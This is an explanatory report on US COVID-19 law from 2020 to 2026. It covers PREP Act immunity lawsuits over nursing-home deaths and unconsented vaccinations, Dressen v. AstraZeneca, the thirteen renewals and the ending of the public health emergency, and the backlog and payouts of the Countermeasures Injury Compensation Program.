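On June 30, 2026, HHS announced that it would end its COVID-19 emergency use declarations, which let the FDA authorize products it has not approved. Kennedy had determined the day before that circumstances no longer justified them. The declaration for drugs and biological products will end on June 29, 2027, according to the Rural Health Information Hub's summary of the HHS notice (2026). Three others, covering tests, respirators and other medical devices, will end on December 26, 2026, according to the Hub's summary of a second notice (2026).

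The notices do not end the immunity from lawsuits, as Kyrylenko (2026) correctly reported in *Kennedy Ends Covid EUA Declarations, but PREP Act Shield Remains*, though press accounts disagreed on this point. They end four declarations under Section 564 of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, while the immunity comes from a separate declaration under the PREP Act. FDA's guide to these powers, *Emergency Use Authorization*, describes a PREP Act declaration as "distinct from, and not dependent on" emergency use declarations.

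The FDA revoked the emergency authorizations for COVID-19 vaccines on August 27, 2025 and issued ordinary approvals for people at higher risk, as RAPS's *FDA approves updated COVID vaccines* (2025) reported. Kennedy said this fulfilled a promise to end the COVID-19 emergency, though the public health emergency had ended two years earlier. The liability declaration still covered the vaccines because it separately protects licensed COVID-19 vaccines through 2029. Immunity is less certain for a shot given to someone outside the approved groups, since that provision requires the vaccine to be used "pursuant to" its license.

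Ending the emergency use declarations will still narrow the immunity in practice. An unapproved test or drug qualifies for protection largely because it has an emergency authorization. Once that authorization ends, use of the product will generally fall outside the PREP Act unless the product is approved or is part of authorized research. Claims over earlier use will remain barred.

A drug's maker can have less liability protection after full approval than under emergency authorization, because the eleventh and twelfth amendments did not give approved drugs the same lasting protection as licensed vaccines and approved tests. The antiviral Paxlovid has full approval for certain adults but only emergency authorization for adolescents, according to the FDA's *Coronavirus (COVID-19)*. As the declaration is worded, treating an adolescent with Paxlovid is covered until the authorization lapses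 in June 2027, but treating an adult is covered only if the drug was supplied under a federal agreement or an applicable emergency declaration is still in effect.

HHS appears not to have amended the declaration since December 2024. Trial's *Restoring Remedies for Serious Vaccine Injuries* (June 2026) treated the twelfth amendment as current and said the immunity "remains in effect". Unless Kennedy or a successor narrows the declaration, the immunity will run to the end of 2029.

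## Lawsuits over nursing home deaths and the limits of immunity, 2020–2026

By early 2022, COVID-19 had killed more than 200,000 residents and staff of US long-term care facilities, according to KFF. Many families sued, and the homes claimed immunity under the PREP Act. Appeals courts refused to let the homes move most of these cases into federal court. Several also held that the immunity did not cover a home accused of taking no precautions. The immunity protected defendants much more strongly when they had used a vaccine, even if they had done so without consent or after promising to pay for injuries.

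### A typical case

Joseph Maglioli, Dale Petry, Wanda Kaegi and Stephen Blaine lived in two New Jersey nursing homes under the same ownership and died of COVID-19. More than 50 residents of the two homes died, according to Public Citizen's *Estate of Maglioli v. Alliance HC Holdings LLC*. The four estates sued in state court for negligence and wrongful death. They alleged that the homes had failed to provide protective equipment, diagnose and treat the disease properly, or monitor food preparation, and had let in visitors and employees without checking their temperatures or requiring masks.

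The homes moved the cases to federal court, a step called removal, and argued that the PREP Act displaced the families' claims. A federal judge sent the cases back to state court in August 2020, and the homes appealed. The Third Circuit decided the appeal in *Estate of Joseph Maglioli v. Alliance HC Holdings, LLC* (2021), apparently the first ruling by a federal appeals court on the issue. The judges remarked that the story in all such cases was "essentially the same" and listed 20 trial court rulings that had returned similar suits to state court and only one that had not.

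The appeal concerned which court should hear the case, not whether the homes were immune. The Third Circuit said the PREP Act might have displaced the families' claims, but that this was "not for us to decide." State judges can apply a federal immunity, so the homes could still raise that defense in state court after failing to move the case to federal court.

### Why the cases went back to state court

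A family that sues under state law can usually stay in state court if the two sides are from the same state. A defense under federal law doesn't change this, because the plaintiff's own claim determines where the case belongs. The homes relied mainly on two exceptions.

One was complete preemption. In ordinary preemption, a federal law overrides a state law, and a defendant can raise that defense in any court. Complete preemption applies when Congress has replaced a whole type of state claim with a federal one, so courts treat even a complaint that mentions only state law as a federal claim. The Supreme Court has found it in only three statutes, which concern union contracts, employee benefits and the interest that national banks charge.

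The PREP Act creates only one federal claim, for willful misconduct. The Third Circuit agreed that this claim completely preempts state claims of the same kind, but the estates had alleged negligence. In seeking punitive damages, they called the homes' conduct "grossly reckless, willful, and wanton", but they did not allege that anyone had acted for a wrongful purpose, as the federal claim requires. The homes also argued that the Act's compensation fund had replaced negligence suits. The court answered that a fund run by an agency is not a right to sue, and that no appeals court had found complete preemption on that basis.

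The Ninth Circuit went further in a case about Ricardo Saldana, who died in a California nursing home in April 2020. His family's suit did include a claim for willful misconduct under state law. In *Saldana v. Glenhaven Healthcare*, Judge Karen Schreier (2022) wrote that even if the Act displaced that claim, this would not show that Congress had meant to replace all the others. She concluded that the PREP Act was not a complete preemption statute.

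The other exception, federal-officer removal, lets federal officials and people "acting under" them move state cases to federal court. It is meant to stop states from interfering with federal work by putting the people who do it on trial. A private contractor making something the government needs can qualify. The homes argued that federal agencies had enlisted them to fight the virus, sent them detailed instructions and classed them as critical infrastructure.

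The courts replied that obeying rules, even detailed ones, is different from helping an agency do its own job. The Supreme Court had already held this in a case about a heavily regulated cigarette company. Much of the material the homes cited was only advice, and the critical infrastructure list they were on also included clergy, plumbers and dry cleaners.

HHS had sided with the homes on complete preemption in its legal opinions and in amendments to the COVID-19 declaration. The Third Circuit gave those statements no weight, because Congress had not authorized HHS to decide which cases federal courts may hear. It also rejected the secretary's claim of authority to set the balance between federal and state power, because the provision HHS cited only limits court review.

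By late 2024 at least eight federal appeals courts had refused to treat these negligence claims as federal: the Second, Third, Fifth, Sixth, Seventh, Eighth, Ninth and Eleventh Circuits. The Supreme Court declined to hear the Saldana case in November 2022.

In *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, David Zarmi (2024), a lawyer for another California home, asked the Supreme Court to reconsider. He argued that leaving these cases in state courts could produce 50 different readings of a law meant to protect health workers uniformly. He also pointed out that the law professor Erwin Chemerinsky had cited complete preemption as one reason for opposing the bill in 2005.

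Zarmi's argument was persuasive for willful misconduct, because the Act makes that claim "an exclusive Federal cause of action" that can be brought only in one court in Washington. His argument was weaker for negligence, because Congress chose not to create a federal negligence claim, and a case does not become federal just because state courts disagree about a federal defense.

### The cost in delay

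Defendants normally cannot appeal an order that sends a case back to state court. They can if federal-officer removal was one of their grounds for moving the case to federal court, and in 2021 the Supreme Court held that the appeals court must then review their other grounds too. Nursing homes that raised the federal-officer argument could therefore appeal, even though courts kept rejecting it.

| Case | Resident's death | Trial judge returned the case | Appeals court agreed |
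|---|---|---|---|
| Maglioli (New Jersey) | 2020 | August 2020 | October 2021 |
| Saldana (California) | April 2020 | 2020 | February 2022 |
| Sigala (California) | January 2021 | June 2022 | October 2023 |
| Schleider (Florida) | Mid-2020 | 2021 | October 2024 |

The Florida case took longest partly because the Eleventh Circuit took two and a half years to rule after hearing arguments in April 2022, according to Law360's *Howard Schleider, et al v. GVDB Operations, LLC, et al*. An Alabama family whose suit had reached federal court in 2021 also had to wait for that decision, and the court disposed of the appeal in its case in a short opinion in January 2025. Some families may have made progress in the meantime, because an appeal does not always stop a case that has returned to state court. But those who had to wait lost years to the dispute over where to sue, and in that time witnesses could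 move away, forget or die.

Nursing homes kept appealing after the law was fairly clear. The Ninth Circuit rejected 25 of these appeals on one day in June 2023, in nearly identical memoranda. The company that had lost in *Maglioli* raised the same arguments in other suits, and the Third Circuit rejected them again in 2024. Much of the legal work was repetitive. For example, Zarmi's account of Anna Sigala's death in January 2021 ends with a sentence about a man who went to a hospital in April 2020, apparently left over from another case.

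The first removals were reasonable, since HHS supported the homes' reading and no appeals court had ruled. Later removals were harder to justify, at least in regions where an appeals court had already rejected the same arguments. Federal judges can make a defendant pay the other side's costs for a frivolous removal, as the Eleventh Circuit reminded them in the Schleider case. Congress had wanted to spare covered persons the expense of litigation, but the homes spent years in court without a ruling on whether they were immune.

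### Failing to act and using a product

PREP Act immunity applies only to losses causally linked to the "administration" or "use" of a covered product. Sara Schleider's family alleged that her assisted living facility had provided no appropriate countermeasures. In *Schleider v. GVDB Operations, LLC*, Judge Barbara Lagoa (2024) reasoned that if the facility had used no covered product, her death could not have resulted from the use of one. The facility was therefore not entitled to immunity, at least at that stage of the case. The Fifth, Sixth and Seventh Circuits had taken a similar view. The Sixth Circuit wrote that a claim that a home failed to use masks "differs in kind" from a claim that using them caused a death.

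The compensation fund is another reason for this reading. It pays only for injuries "directly caused by the administration or use" of a product, so it pays nothing to the family of someone who died after catching the virus because nobody wore a mask. If immunity covered that death, the family could neither sue nor claim from the fund. The Petrie-Flom Center (2021) warned that treating such claims as federal would be an "unprecedented expansion" of the Act, extending it from injuries caused by vaccines or faulty equipment to general failures of infection control.

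HHS's view that immunity can cover rationing decisions fared better. The Ninth Circuit accepted a version of it in *Maney v. Brown* (2024), a suit by Oregon prisoners whom the state had given lower priority for vaccines than prison staff. The court held that deciding who should get the vaccine first was part of administering it, so the officials were immune from damages.

Many cases fall between rationing and total neglect. A home might test its residents but ignore the results for days, or hand out masks but tell staff to wear the same one all week. Because it used covered products, even carelessly, it has a better claim to immunity than a home that did nothing. This fits the Act's aim of encouraging people to use emergency products, but it seems unfair to residents, who may be no safer in the careless home. It also gives plaintiffs' lawyers a reason to allege total neglect. Courts considering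 removal rely mainly on the complaint, so a home may regain its immunity defense later if the evidence shows that staff used some protective equipment.

The trade publication McKnight's reported that state and federal courts still interpreted the Act's coverage differently even after the Supreme Court declined to hear the Saldana case.

### State immunity laws

During the pandemic, more than 20 states gave nursing homes another defense by granting them some protection, by statute or governor's order. This defense was often more useful against claims of inaction, because many of these measures covered care affected by the pandemic whether or not anyone had used a drug, test or mask. But unlike the PREP Act, most left homes liable for gross negligence or recklessness.

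New York's law, passed in April 2020, applied to treatment from early March. It made nursing homes immune from ordinary negligence claims if they had acted in good faith and the outbreak had affected the care they gave. Families could still sue for gross negligence or recklessness, but decisions resulting from a shortage of staff or resources did not count as either. The legislature narrowed the law in August 2020 and repealed it in April 2021. State appeals courts have generally held that the repeal did not apply to earlier deaths, so families who lost someone in the first wave still have to meet the higher standard.

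New Jersey passed a law with similar exceptions the same month. The Maglioli complaints' accusation of gross recklessness did not make the cases federal, but it could therefore still matter in state court. Florida did not act until March 2021, when it passed a law that required proof of gross negligence or intentional misconduct for new COVID-19 claims against health care providers and generally gave people one year to sue.

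Nursing homes argued that they needed protection because they were short of masks, tests and staff, and because federal advice changed from week to week. This is a fair reason not to judge a home in April 2020 by the standards of an ordinary year, though courts in negligence cases already consider what was reasonable in the circumstances. Immunity was dangerous mainly because it removed one of the few outside checks on homes while they were closed to visitors and inspectors came less often. It is hard to tell whether immunity made care worse, because the laws, the shortages and the visitor bans all began within a few weeks of one another.

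### Vaccination without consent

Families in the nursing home cases usually complained that staff had not used a product. Parents have brought the opposite complaint when someone vaccinated their child without their consent. In 2012, a New York appeals court held that the PREP Act barred an early suit of this kind, in which a nurse at a school clinic had given a kindergartner the H1N1 vaccine without a parent's permission.

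Vermont's Supreme Court reached the same result in *Politella v. Windham Southeast School District* (2024). A father had told his six-year-old son's school that the boy should not get a COVID-19 vaccine. According to the complaint, staff at a school clinic labeled him with another child's name and vaccinated him despite his protests. The court held that the school district and its staff were immune.

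North Carolina's Supreme Court set a different limit on immunity in *Happel v. Guilford County Board of Education* (2025). Tanner Smith, aged 14, had gone to a clinic at a school for a COVID-19 test. His family said that workers could not reach his mother by phone and vaccinated him over his objection. The court held, by five votes to two, that the PREP Act barred the family's battery claim but not their claims under the state constitution, which concerned a parent's right to control a child's upbringing and the boy's right to refuse treatment. The majority read "loss" in the Act to mean the kinds of injury for which people ordinarily sue in tort, the branch of law that covers negligence and battery.

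This reading preserves a remedy for a serious wrong, but it is hard to reconcile with the Act's definition of loss as "any type of loss". The Vermont result follows the text more closely, but it leaves parents with little recourse when a school ignores their refusal. It is unclear whether anyone in Congress in 2005 had considered patients who refused consent.

State governments have also tried to get around the immunity. Texas sued Pfizer under its consumer protection law in 2023 for allegedly exaggerating how well its vaccine worked, and Kansas brought a similar suit in 2024. A federal judge dismissed the Texas case in December 2024, partly because of the PREP Act. Texas was suing over advertising rather than a patient's injury, but the Act expressly covers claims connected with a product's marketing and promotion.

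### Dressen v. AstraZeneca

In November 2020, Brianne Dressen took part in a trial of AstraZeneca's COVID-19 vaccine. The consent form she signed said the company would pay the reasonable costs of treating any "research injuries" she had not caused herself. It also warned that a federal order might limit her right to sue. She suffered debilitating injuries after the injection. When AstraZeneca rejected her request for care and compensation, she sued for breach of contract.

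In November 2024 a federal judge in Utah let Dressen's case proceed. He reasoned that the vaccine could not by itself cause a breach of contract, and that Dressen was suing over a separate promise. He also thought it would be absurd if a company could refuse to pay volunteers even the $125 it had promised for each study visit.

The Tenth Circuit reversed his ruling on July 23, 2026. Judge Harris Hartz's opinion, in FindLaw's *Dressen v. AstraZeneca AB*, holds that PREP Act immunity covers all claims for loss that meet the Act's causation requirement, including breach-of-contract claims. The Act does not limit immunity to torts, and Dressen sought money for kinds of harm the Act lists, such as physical and emotional injury. Congress knew how to write an exception for contract claims, because it had expressly exempted some from a law protecting gun makers about two months before passing the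 PREP Act.

The court's test for causation was whether Dressen would have had a claim if she had never received the vaccine. She would not have, so the vaccine was one cause of her loss even if the broken promise was another. The court said this test would not cover every contract claim against a protected company.

The court also worried that injured people could avoid the immunity by presenting an ordinary injury claim as a breach of contract, for example by arguing that a manufacturer had implicitly promised a safe product. That risk is real for implied promises but much smaller when a company has put a specific promise in writing. AstraZeneca wrote the form, knew about the PREP Act at the time, and used the promise to reassure people who were taking a risk for everyone else's benefit. The judges acknowledged that immunity this broad may be bad policy but left that question to Congress.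 They were not persuaded by the North Carolina court's narrower reading of "loss."

Dressen also argued that AstraZeneca had given up its immunity by making the promise, but the trial judge had not ruled on that argument. The Tenth Circuit sent the case back for the judge to decide whether a company can waive PREP Act immunity and, if so, whether AstraZeneca did. More than five years after the injection, no court had decided whether the company owed her the money.

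## Renewing and ending the public health emergency, 2020–2023

The health secretary alone decided how long the COVID-19 public health emergency would last. Alex Azar and his successor, Xavier Becerra, renewed the 90-day Section 319 determination 13 times. Azar had backdated the emergency to January 27, 2020, and it lasted 1,200 days, until May 11, 2023. By its last year it had become hard to end, mainly because Congress had made millions of people's health insurance depend on it.

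### Thirteen renewals

The dates below are those on which the secretary signed, as ASPR lists them.

| Renewal | Signed | Secretary | Days since the emergency began |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | April 21, 2020 | Azar | 85 |
| 2 | July 23, 2020 | Azar | 178 |
| 3 | October 2, 2020 | Azar | 249 |
| 4 | January 7, 2021 | Azar | 346 |
| 5 | April 15, 2021 | Becerra | 444 |
| 6 | July 19, 2021 | Becerra | 539 |
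| 7 | October 15, 2021 | Becerra | 627 |
| 8 | January 14, 2022 | Becerra | 718 |
| 9 | April 12, 2022 | Becerra | 806 |
| 10 | July 15, 2022 | Becerra | 900 |
| 11 | October 13, 2022 | Becerra | 990 |
| 12 | January 11, 2023 | Becerra | 1,080 |
| 13 | February 9, 2023 | Becerra | 1,109 |

The HHS secretary can sign a renewal well before the current period ends. Azar signed the October 2020 renewal three weeks before it took effect on October 23, according to AHA's *HHS renews COVID-19 national public health emergency declaration*. The renewal he signed on January 7, 2021 took effect the day after President Biden's inauguration, so the new administration began with the emergency already extended for 90 days.

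The renewal notices contain almost no reasoning. The one from April 2022, *Renewal of Determination That A Public Health Emergency Exists* (Becerra, 2022), is a single sentence that mostly lists earlier renewals. Becerra cited "the continued consequences" of the pandemic as his reason and wrote that he had consulted public health officials "as necessary". He did not name the officials, give any figures for deaths or hospital admissions, or explain which powers he still needed. His January 2023 renewal (Becerra, 2023) used the same sentence with three more dates.

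This was legal, because Section 319 lets the secretary renew on the same facts as before. It also did little harm in the first two years, when it was obvious that hospitals were struggling. From the spring of 2022, after the Omicron wave had receded, people could reasonably disagree about whether the emergency continued, but the notices contained no reasoning for them to dispute.

### Whether the 90-day limit prompted a fresh look

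In January 2021 Acting Secretary Norris Cochran wrote to the governors that the emergency would "likely remain in place for the entirety of 2021" (HHS (2021)). HHS had in effect announced the April, July and October renewals before anyone could know what the pandemic would look like then. Cochran also promised to give states 60 days' notice before ending the emergency or letting it expire.

The states had good reason to want notice, since they were budgeting around federal money that would stop soon after the emergency ended. But the promise changed how the 90-day limit worked. To let a determination lapse on time, HHS now had to tell the states within about 30 days of the previous renewal. If it didn't, everyone knew another renewal was coming, which is why CNN's *Biden administration renews Covid-19 public health emergency* called the January 2023 renewal an expected step. Case numbers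 were rising again that month, which would have been a reasonable ground for renewing, but HHS had effectively made the decision in November.

Secretaries sometimes let a public health emergency lapse. Becerra declared one for mpox in August 2022, renewed it once and then let it expire. An earlier secretary had also let the H1N1 influenza emergency expire. Both outbreaks had subsided, and few benefits depended on either determination.

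The opioid emergency, which dates from 2017, has not ended. By August 2026 ASPR's list showed 35 renewals, the latest signed on June 4, 2026, with another due by September. The renewal that Kennedy (2026) signed in March uses the same formula as the COVID-19 notices, including the phrase "continued consequences." Overdose deaths from all drugs fell from more than 111,000 in 2023 to about 68,000 in late 2025, according to the Kansas Hospital Association's *Current Report Articles* (2026), with no visible effect on the renewals. The problem was still serious when Kennedy first renewed the emergency in March 2025, with around 150 people dying a day, according to NACo's *HHS renews Public Health Emergency Declaration to address national opioid crisis*. But a secretary who renews whether deaths are rising or falling is not using the 90-day limit to decide whether there is still an emergency.

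Renewing the opioid emergency has few drawbacks, and ending it would look like giving up on fighting addiction. The pressure to renew the COVID-19 emergency was stronger, because ending it would have taken benefits away from people.

### What came to depend on the emergency

Under permanent law, the Section 1135 waivers and some of the rules that let doctors prescribe controlled drugs by video already depended on the public health emergency. Congress tied many more provisions to it in its relief laws, including one that raised Medicare's payment for treating a COVID-19 inpatient by 20 percent for as long as the emergency lasted. The Congressional Research Service found such provisions in fields including nutrition assistance, telecommunications, military construction and veterans' affairs. It warned that it might be hard to determine how ending the emergency would affect a particular program,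 since some also depended on other declarations or on how an agency interpreted its own powers.

The renewals mattered most for Medicaid. In March 2020 Congress raised the federal share of most Medicaid costs by 6.2 percentage points, so a state that normally received 50 percent would get 56.2 percent, or an extra $62 million on $1 billion of spending. The increase lasted until the end of the quarter in which the emergency ended, so a renewal that extended the emergency even a few days into a new quarter gave states three more months of the higher rate.

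In return, states had to keep almost everyone enrolled until the emergency ended. They normally check at least once a year whether each person still qualifies, and remove those who have started earning too much or have moved away. The rule made sense in 2020, when people were losing jobs and the insurance that came with them, and nobody could have picked the right end date. Tying the rule to the emergency meant it would last as long as it was needed, provided the secretary ended the emergency when the need had passed.

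Each renewal made the next one harder to refuse. In December 2022, 25 Republican governors wrote that states had added 20 million people to Medicaid since the start of the pandemic, a 30 percent increase, which implies a total of roughly 87 million. FGA, an advocacy group that opposed the enrollment rule, quoted the figures approvingly. Some of the 20 million had become eligible during the pandemic and still were. Others had found jobs with insurance and no longer qualified, but states had put off three years of checks and could not easily tell the two groups apart. Once the rule ended, states would have to review everyone, and some people who still qualified would lose their insurance because they had missed a letter or a form.

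In the Office of the Governor of Montana's *Joint Letter to President Biden on the Public Health Emergency*, the governors complained that the emergency was "artificially growing" their Medicaid population. News From The States reported that they put the cost to states at hundreds of millions of dollars. The extra federal money offset at least part of that. Even so, the governors asked for the emergency to expire in April 2023 rather than immediately, and they wanted to know well in advance.

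Congress dealt with the problem in a spending law that Biden signed at the end of that month. The law gave the Medicaid rule an end date that did not depend on the emergency. States could start removing people on April 1, 2023, and the extra federal money would shrink in steps over the rest of the year.

### "The pandemic is over"

In September 2022 Biden said on *60 Minutes* that "the pandemic is over", adding that the country still had a problem with COVID-19. Becerra renewed the emergency less than a month later. The law allowed the renewal, but it was hard to defend alongside Biden's remark, which opponents quoted for months.

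On November 15 the Senate voted 61–37 to end the separate national emergency that President Trump had declared. The House, which Democrats then controlled, did not vote on the resolution. The governors cited the Senate vote in their letter, as quoted by SuperTalk Mississippi, a radio network. The national emergency was easier to bring to a vote than the public health emergency, because Section 319 has no fast-track procedure for such a vote. But most of the benefits at issue, including the Medicaid rule, depended on the secretary's determination of a public health emergency.

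Republicans took control of the House in January 2023. That month, an unnamed administration official told The Hill that the secretary would decide when to end the emergency "based on the best available data and science", and that any suggestion of a set end date was untrue (*White House extends COVID-19 public health emergency once again*, 2023). On January 30, the day before the House was due to vote, the White House budget office announced that both emergencies would end on May 11.

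The announcement came in the Office of Management and Budget's *Statement of Administration Policy* (2023), which opposed two Republican measures. Representative Brett Guthrie's H.R. 382 would have ended the public health emergency as soon as it became law, and Representative Paul Gosar's H.J. Res. 7 would have done the same to the national emergency. The budget office stressed that neither emergency imposed mask rules, vaccine mandates or limits on schools and businesses. It argued for waiting because a sudden end would cause disruption.

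Part of that case was strong, because hospitals and nursing homes had worked under relaxed rules for almost three years and needed time to retrain staff and change their billing. The budget office's warning that tens of millions of people might abruptly lose health insurance was less convincing, because the December law had already given Medicaid a separate timetable. The same law had extended most of Medicare's telehealth rules through 2024, although patients who relied on video appointments for controlled drugs could still lose access to them. The budget office also argued that H.R. 382 would end the Title 42 expulsions at once and bring in thousands more migrants a day, so the administration was defending a health emergency partly because of its effect on the border.

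The House passed H.R. 382 by 220 votes to 210 on January 31, but the bill went no further. H.J. Res. 7 passed the House 229–197 the next day and the Senate 68–23 in late March. Biden signed it on April 10, which ended the national emergency a month earlier than he had planned but left the public health emergency in place. The national emergency had supported, among other things, the pause in student loan payments.

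### The last renewal

The January renewal would have expired on April 11, but Becerra signed another on February 9, effective two days later, so that the new 90 days would end on May 11. Becerra (2023) added a reason that had not appeared in the earlier notices, "to allow for an organized and coordinated transition" out of the emergency. This was considerate to hospitals and states, but the need for a transition is an odd basis for finding that an emergency exists. By this reasoning, an emergency can continue longer after the danger has passed if more depends on it.

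In his letter to governors (HHS (2023)), Becerra noted that he was giving 90 days' notice, 30 more than HHS had promised. He also gave evidence of a kind missing from the renewal notices. Since the peak of the Omicron wave at the end of January 2022, reported cases had fallen by 92 percent, deaths by more than 80 percent and new hospital admissions by nearly 80 percent. These figures strongly support the conclusion that the worst was over, but they don't explain the timing well, since most of the fall had happened by the spring of 2022. Becerra could reasonably have said that he wanted to wait another winter. The emergency expired on May 11 without a further signature, although immunity for many COVID-19 products continued.

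### Which check ended the emergency

The public health emergency could have lapsed under the 90-day limit at 13 points, but the health secretary renewed it each time. The limit did give opponents a regular occasion to ask why the emergency was continuing, and it allowed Becerra to end the emergency by not renewing it again. Courts played an even smaller part. They ruled on particular measures, such as the cruise rules and the border expulsions, but none ended the emergency itself.

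Congress used its formal termination power to end the less important declaration, the national emergency, 31 days early through H.J. Res. 7. H.R. 382 never became law, but it may have hurried the White House into naming a date, since the announcement came the day before the vote. The administration was already considering a final renewal, so the bill probably affected the timing of the announcement more than the decision.

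The December spending law probably did more than any of these to end the emergency. It removed the biggest drawback of ending it, and the White House announced an end date about a month after Biden signed the law. Falling deaths and Biden's remark had already made the emergency awkward to defend, and their influence can't be fully separated from the law's. But the sequence suggests that Congress had more influence when it changed the emergency's effects than when it voted on whether the emergency should continue.

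### Requiring Congress to approve

Some legislators want to reverse the default, so that an emergency ends unless Congress votes to keep it. Senator Mike Lee's ARTICLE ONE Act, first introduced in 2019, would have ended a president's national emergency after 30 days without such a vote, and required another vote for each yearly renewal. The bill covered the National Emergencies Act but not Section 319, though Congress could apply the same rule to the health secretary, as several states have done with their governors. Becerra would then have needed a majority vote in each chamber to renew the emergency, rather than just a one-sentence notice.

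The objection is that Congress might end an emergency while people still need it. The Biden White House made this argument in early 2022 against an earlier Senate resolution to end the national emergency. Its *Statement of Administration Policy* threatened a veto and said that ending the powers "abruptly and prematurely" would be "a reckless and costly mistake". The Senate passed the resolution 48–47 in March 2022, with five senators not voting, when COVID-19 was still killing more than 1,000 Americans a day. Requiring Congress to approve extensions would make a premature end more likely, because an emergency could lapse through deadlock or a crowded calendar without anyone voting to end it. Unless the law guaranteed a vote by simple majority, 41 senators could block an extension.

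Early in a pandemic this danger is probably small. Congress passed the main relief laws of March 2020 by huge margins and would surely have approved an extension that spring. The risk grows later, when the parties disagree about how serious the disease still is. A guaranteed vote and an interval longer than 30 days would reduce it. Giving large benefits their own end dates would also reduce it, because HHS would then lose some of its powers after a missed vote, but Medicaid would not be disrupted.

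## Compensation for people injured by emergency medical products, 2020–2026

By June 1, 2026, people had filed 14,152 claims with the US government's Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program (CICP) for injuries they blamed on COVID-19 vaccines, drugs, tests and other emergency products. The program had paid 60 of them. Nearly half of all claims were still undecided, three years after the public health emergency ended. For most people, the CICP is the only alternative to the lawsuits that the PREP Act bars.

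### How a claim works

The Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), an agency within HHS, runs the program and decides every claim. Claimants must file within one year of receiving the product, regardless of when symptoms appear. Someone who fell ill eleven months after a vaccination would have about a month to suspect a connection and apply.

The program covers only deaths and serious physical injuries, generally those that warrant hospitalization or cause a significant loss of function. Claimants must use medical records to prove what happened. The CDC instructs them to authorize the release of records from every provider who treated the injury, and to submit records going back to a year before the injury.

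GAO's *Medical Countermeasures Injury Compensation*, published in December 2024, describes how HRSA reviews claims. Staff first check whether the claim met the deadline and the paperwork is complete, and give claimants 60 days to supply anything missing. A doctor or other medical reviewer then compares the records with published research, and a second reviewer checks the recommendation. The agency's lawyers look at the file before the program's managers decide.

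The PREP Act requires "compelling, reliable, valid, medical and scientific evidence" that the product directly caused the injury. Falling ill soon after a vaccination is not enough. Claimants do not need this evidence if HHS has listed their injury in a table of presumed injuries and their symptoms began within the period it specifies. The pandemic influenza table, for example, lists Guillain-Barré syndrome after the H1N1 vaccine. HHS had no table for COVID-19 products when it decided the claims described here.

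A claimant who loses has 60 days to ask for reconsideration but cannot submit new documents. A panel from outside the program reviews the file, an HRSA official makes the final decision, and no court can review it. By July 2024, panels had considered 392 requests and reversed three decisions. Those three claimants won only a medical review of their cases.

The program pays injured people's medical expenses and part of their lost income, but generally only what health insurance and other sources have not covered. If a patient's hospital bill is $60,000 and an insurer pays $56,000, the program would pay at most $4,000 toward the bill. If the injury is fatal, survivors can receive a fixed benefit.

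### The older program for routine vaccines

People injured by most routine vaccines use the National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program (VICP) instead. Like the CICP, it does not require proof that anyone was at fault. The Congressional Research Service's *Compensation for COVID-19 Vaccine Injuries* (2025) compares the two programs' rules.

| | CICP | VICP |
|---|---|---|
| Products | Anything a PREP Act declaration covers | Vaccines on a federal list |
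| Deadline for an injury | One year after receiving the product | Three years after the first symptom |
| Proof, if no table applies | Compelling evidence of direct causation | The vaccine more likely than not caused the injury |
| Who decides | HRSA | Special masters of the US Court of Federal Claims |
| Appeal | One reconsideration within HRSA | Two levels of court review |
| Lost income | Up to $50,000 a year, usually with a lifetime cap | Actual and expected losses |
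| Pain and suffering | None | Up to $250,000 |
| Death | Up to $448,575 (fiscal year 2025) | $250,000 |
| Lawyers' fees | None | Paid |
| Source of money | Appropriations by Congress | A tax of 75 cents a dose |

The CICP is more generous than the VICP only in its death benefit. The difference in lawyers' fees matters because proving that a vaccine caused a rare illness takes medical expertise that few patients have. Even petitioners who lose in the VICP can generally recover reasonable fees, according to the Congressional Research Service, so lawyers have reason to take difficult cases.

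The law allows the VICP no more than eight special masters, and more than 3,400 petitions were pending in September 2024. Congress has not raised the caps on payments for death and for pain and suffering since 1986, so inflation has greatly reduced their value.

### Four employees and 13,333 claims

The CICP began taking claims in October 2009 and received 491 in its first decade. GAO found that people had filed another 13,333 pandemic-related claims by June 2024. When the pandemic began, the program had four employees and no way to file online. Staff typed in each mailed claim, which took 20 to 30 minutes.

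In fiscal year 2021, as most Americans were getting their first COVID-19 vaccinations, HRSA received 4,721 claims and began deciding roughly 30. It hired 32 people the following year and brought in contract medical reviewers the year after that. Decisions rose from 91 in fiscal year 2022 to 1,924 in the first ten months of fiscal year 2024. By June 2024, claims that went through medical review took an average of two years. Those that failed the initial eligibility check took an average of 14 months.

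New staff could not solve every problem, because COVID-19 and its vaccines were new and reviewers had little research on which injuries the vaccines could cause. In September 2022, HRSA asked the National Academies to review the evidence, and the results came out in April 2024. Some delay of this kind is unavoidable with a new product, but the one-year filing deadline does not account for it, so claimants had to apply before scientists could tell them whether the vaccines could have caused their injuries.

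The staff shortage was easier to avoid. Congress made its first direct appropriation to the program in fiscal year 2022, more than 15 years after creating it. The PREP Act's supporters had promised fair compensation alongside immunity. Companies received immunity as soon as the COVID-19 declaration took effect, but injured people had to wait for Congress to provide money and for HRSA to hire staff. If the fund is empty, companies keep their immunity, and the only change is that people can sue for willful misconduct sooner.

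HRSA officials told GAO that funding like the VICP's would let them expand more easily in an emergency. The VICP is funded by a tax on each dose, which brings in more money as more people are vaccinated, without Congress having to act. Such a tax would work less well for a vaccine that the government buys and gives away, because the government would in effect be taxing itself, but it would set money aside at the time of purchase.

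### Who received money

As of June 1, 2026, HRSA had decided 7,407 COVID-19 claims and had 6,745 pending, according to its *Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program (CICP) Data* (2026).

| Decision | Claims | Share of decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible for compensation | 109 | 1.5% |
| Denied: medical records not submitted | 2,944 | 39.7% |
| Denied: missed the filing deadline | 2,633 | 35.5% |
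| Denied: not enough proof, or no covered injury | 1,457 | 19.7% |
| Denied: product not covered or not specified | 264 | 3.6% |

Of the 109 eligible claimants, 60 had received money, 45 were waiting for HRSA to calculate their benefits, and four received nothing because they had no expenses the program could pay. A month later, 62 of 7,584 decided claims had led to payment, according to HRSA figures cited in *Congress Urged to Pass the Vaccine Injury Compensation Modernization Act* by mctlaw, a law firm that represents vaccine claimants. That is about 0.8 percent, although the firm puts it at less than 0.1 percent.

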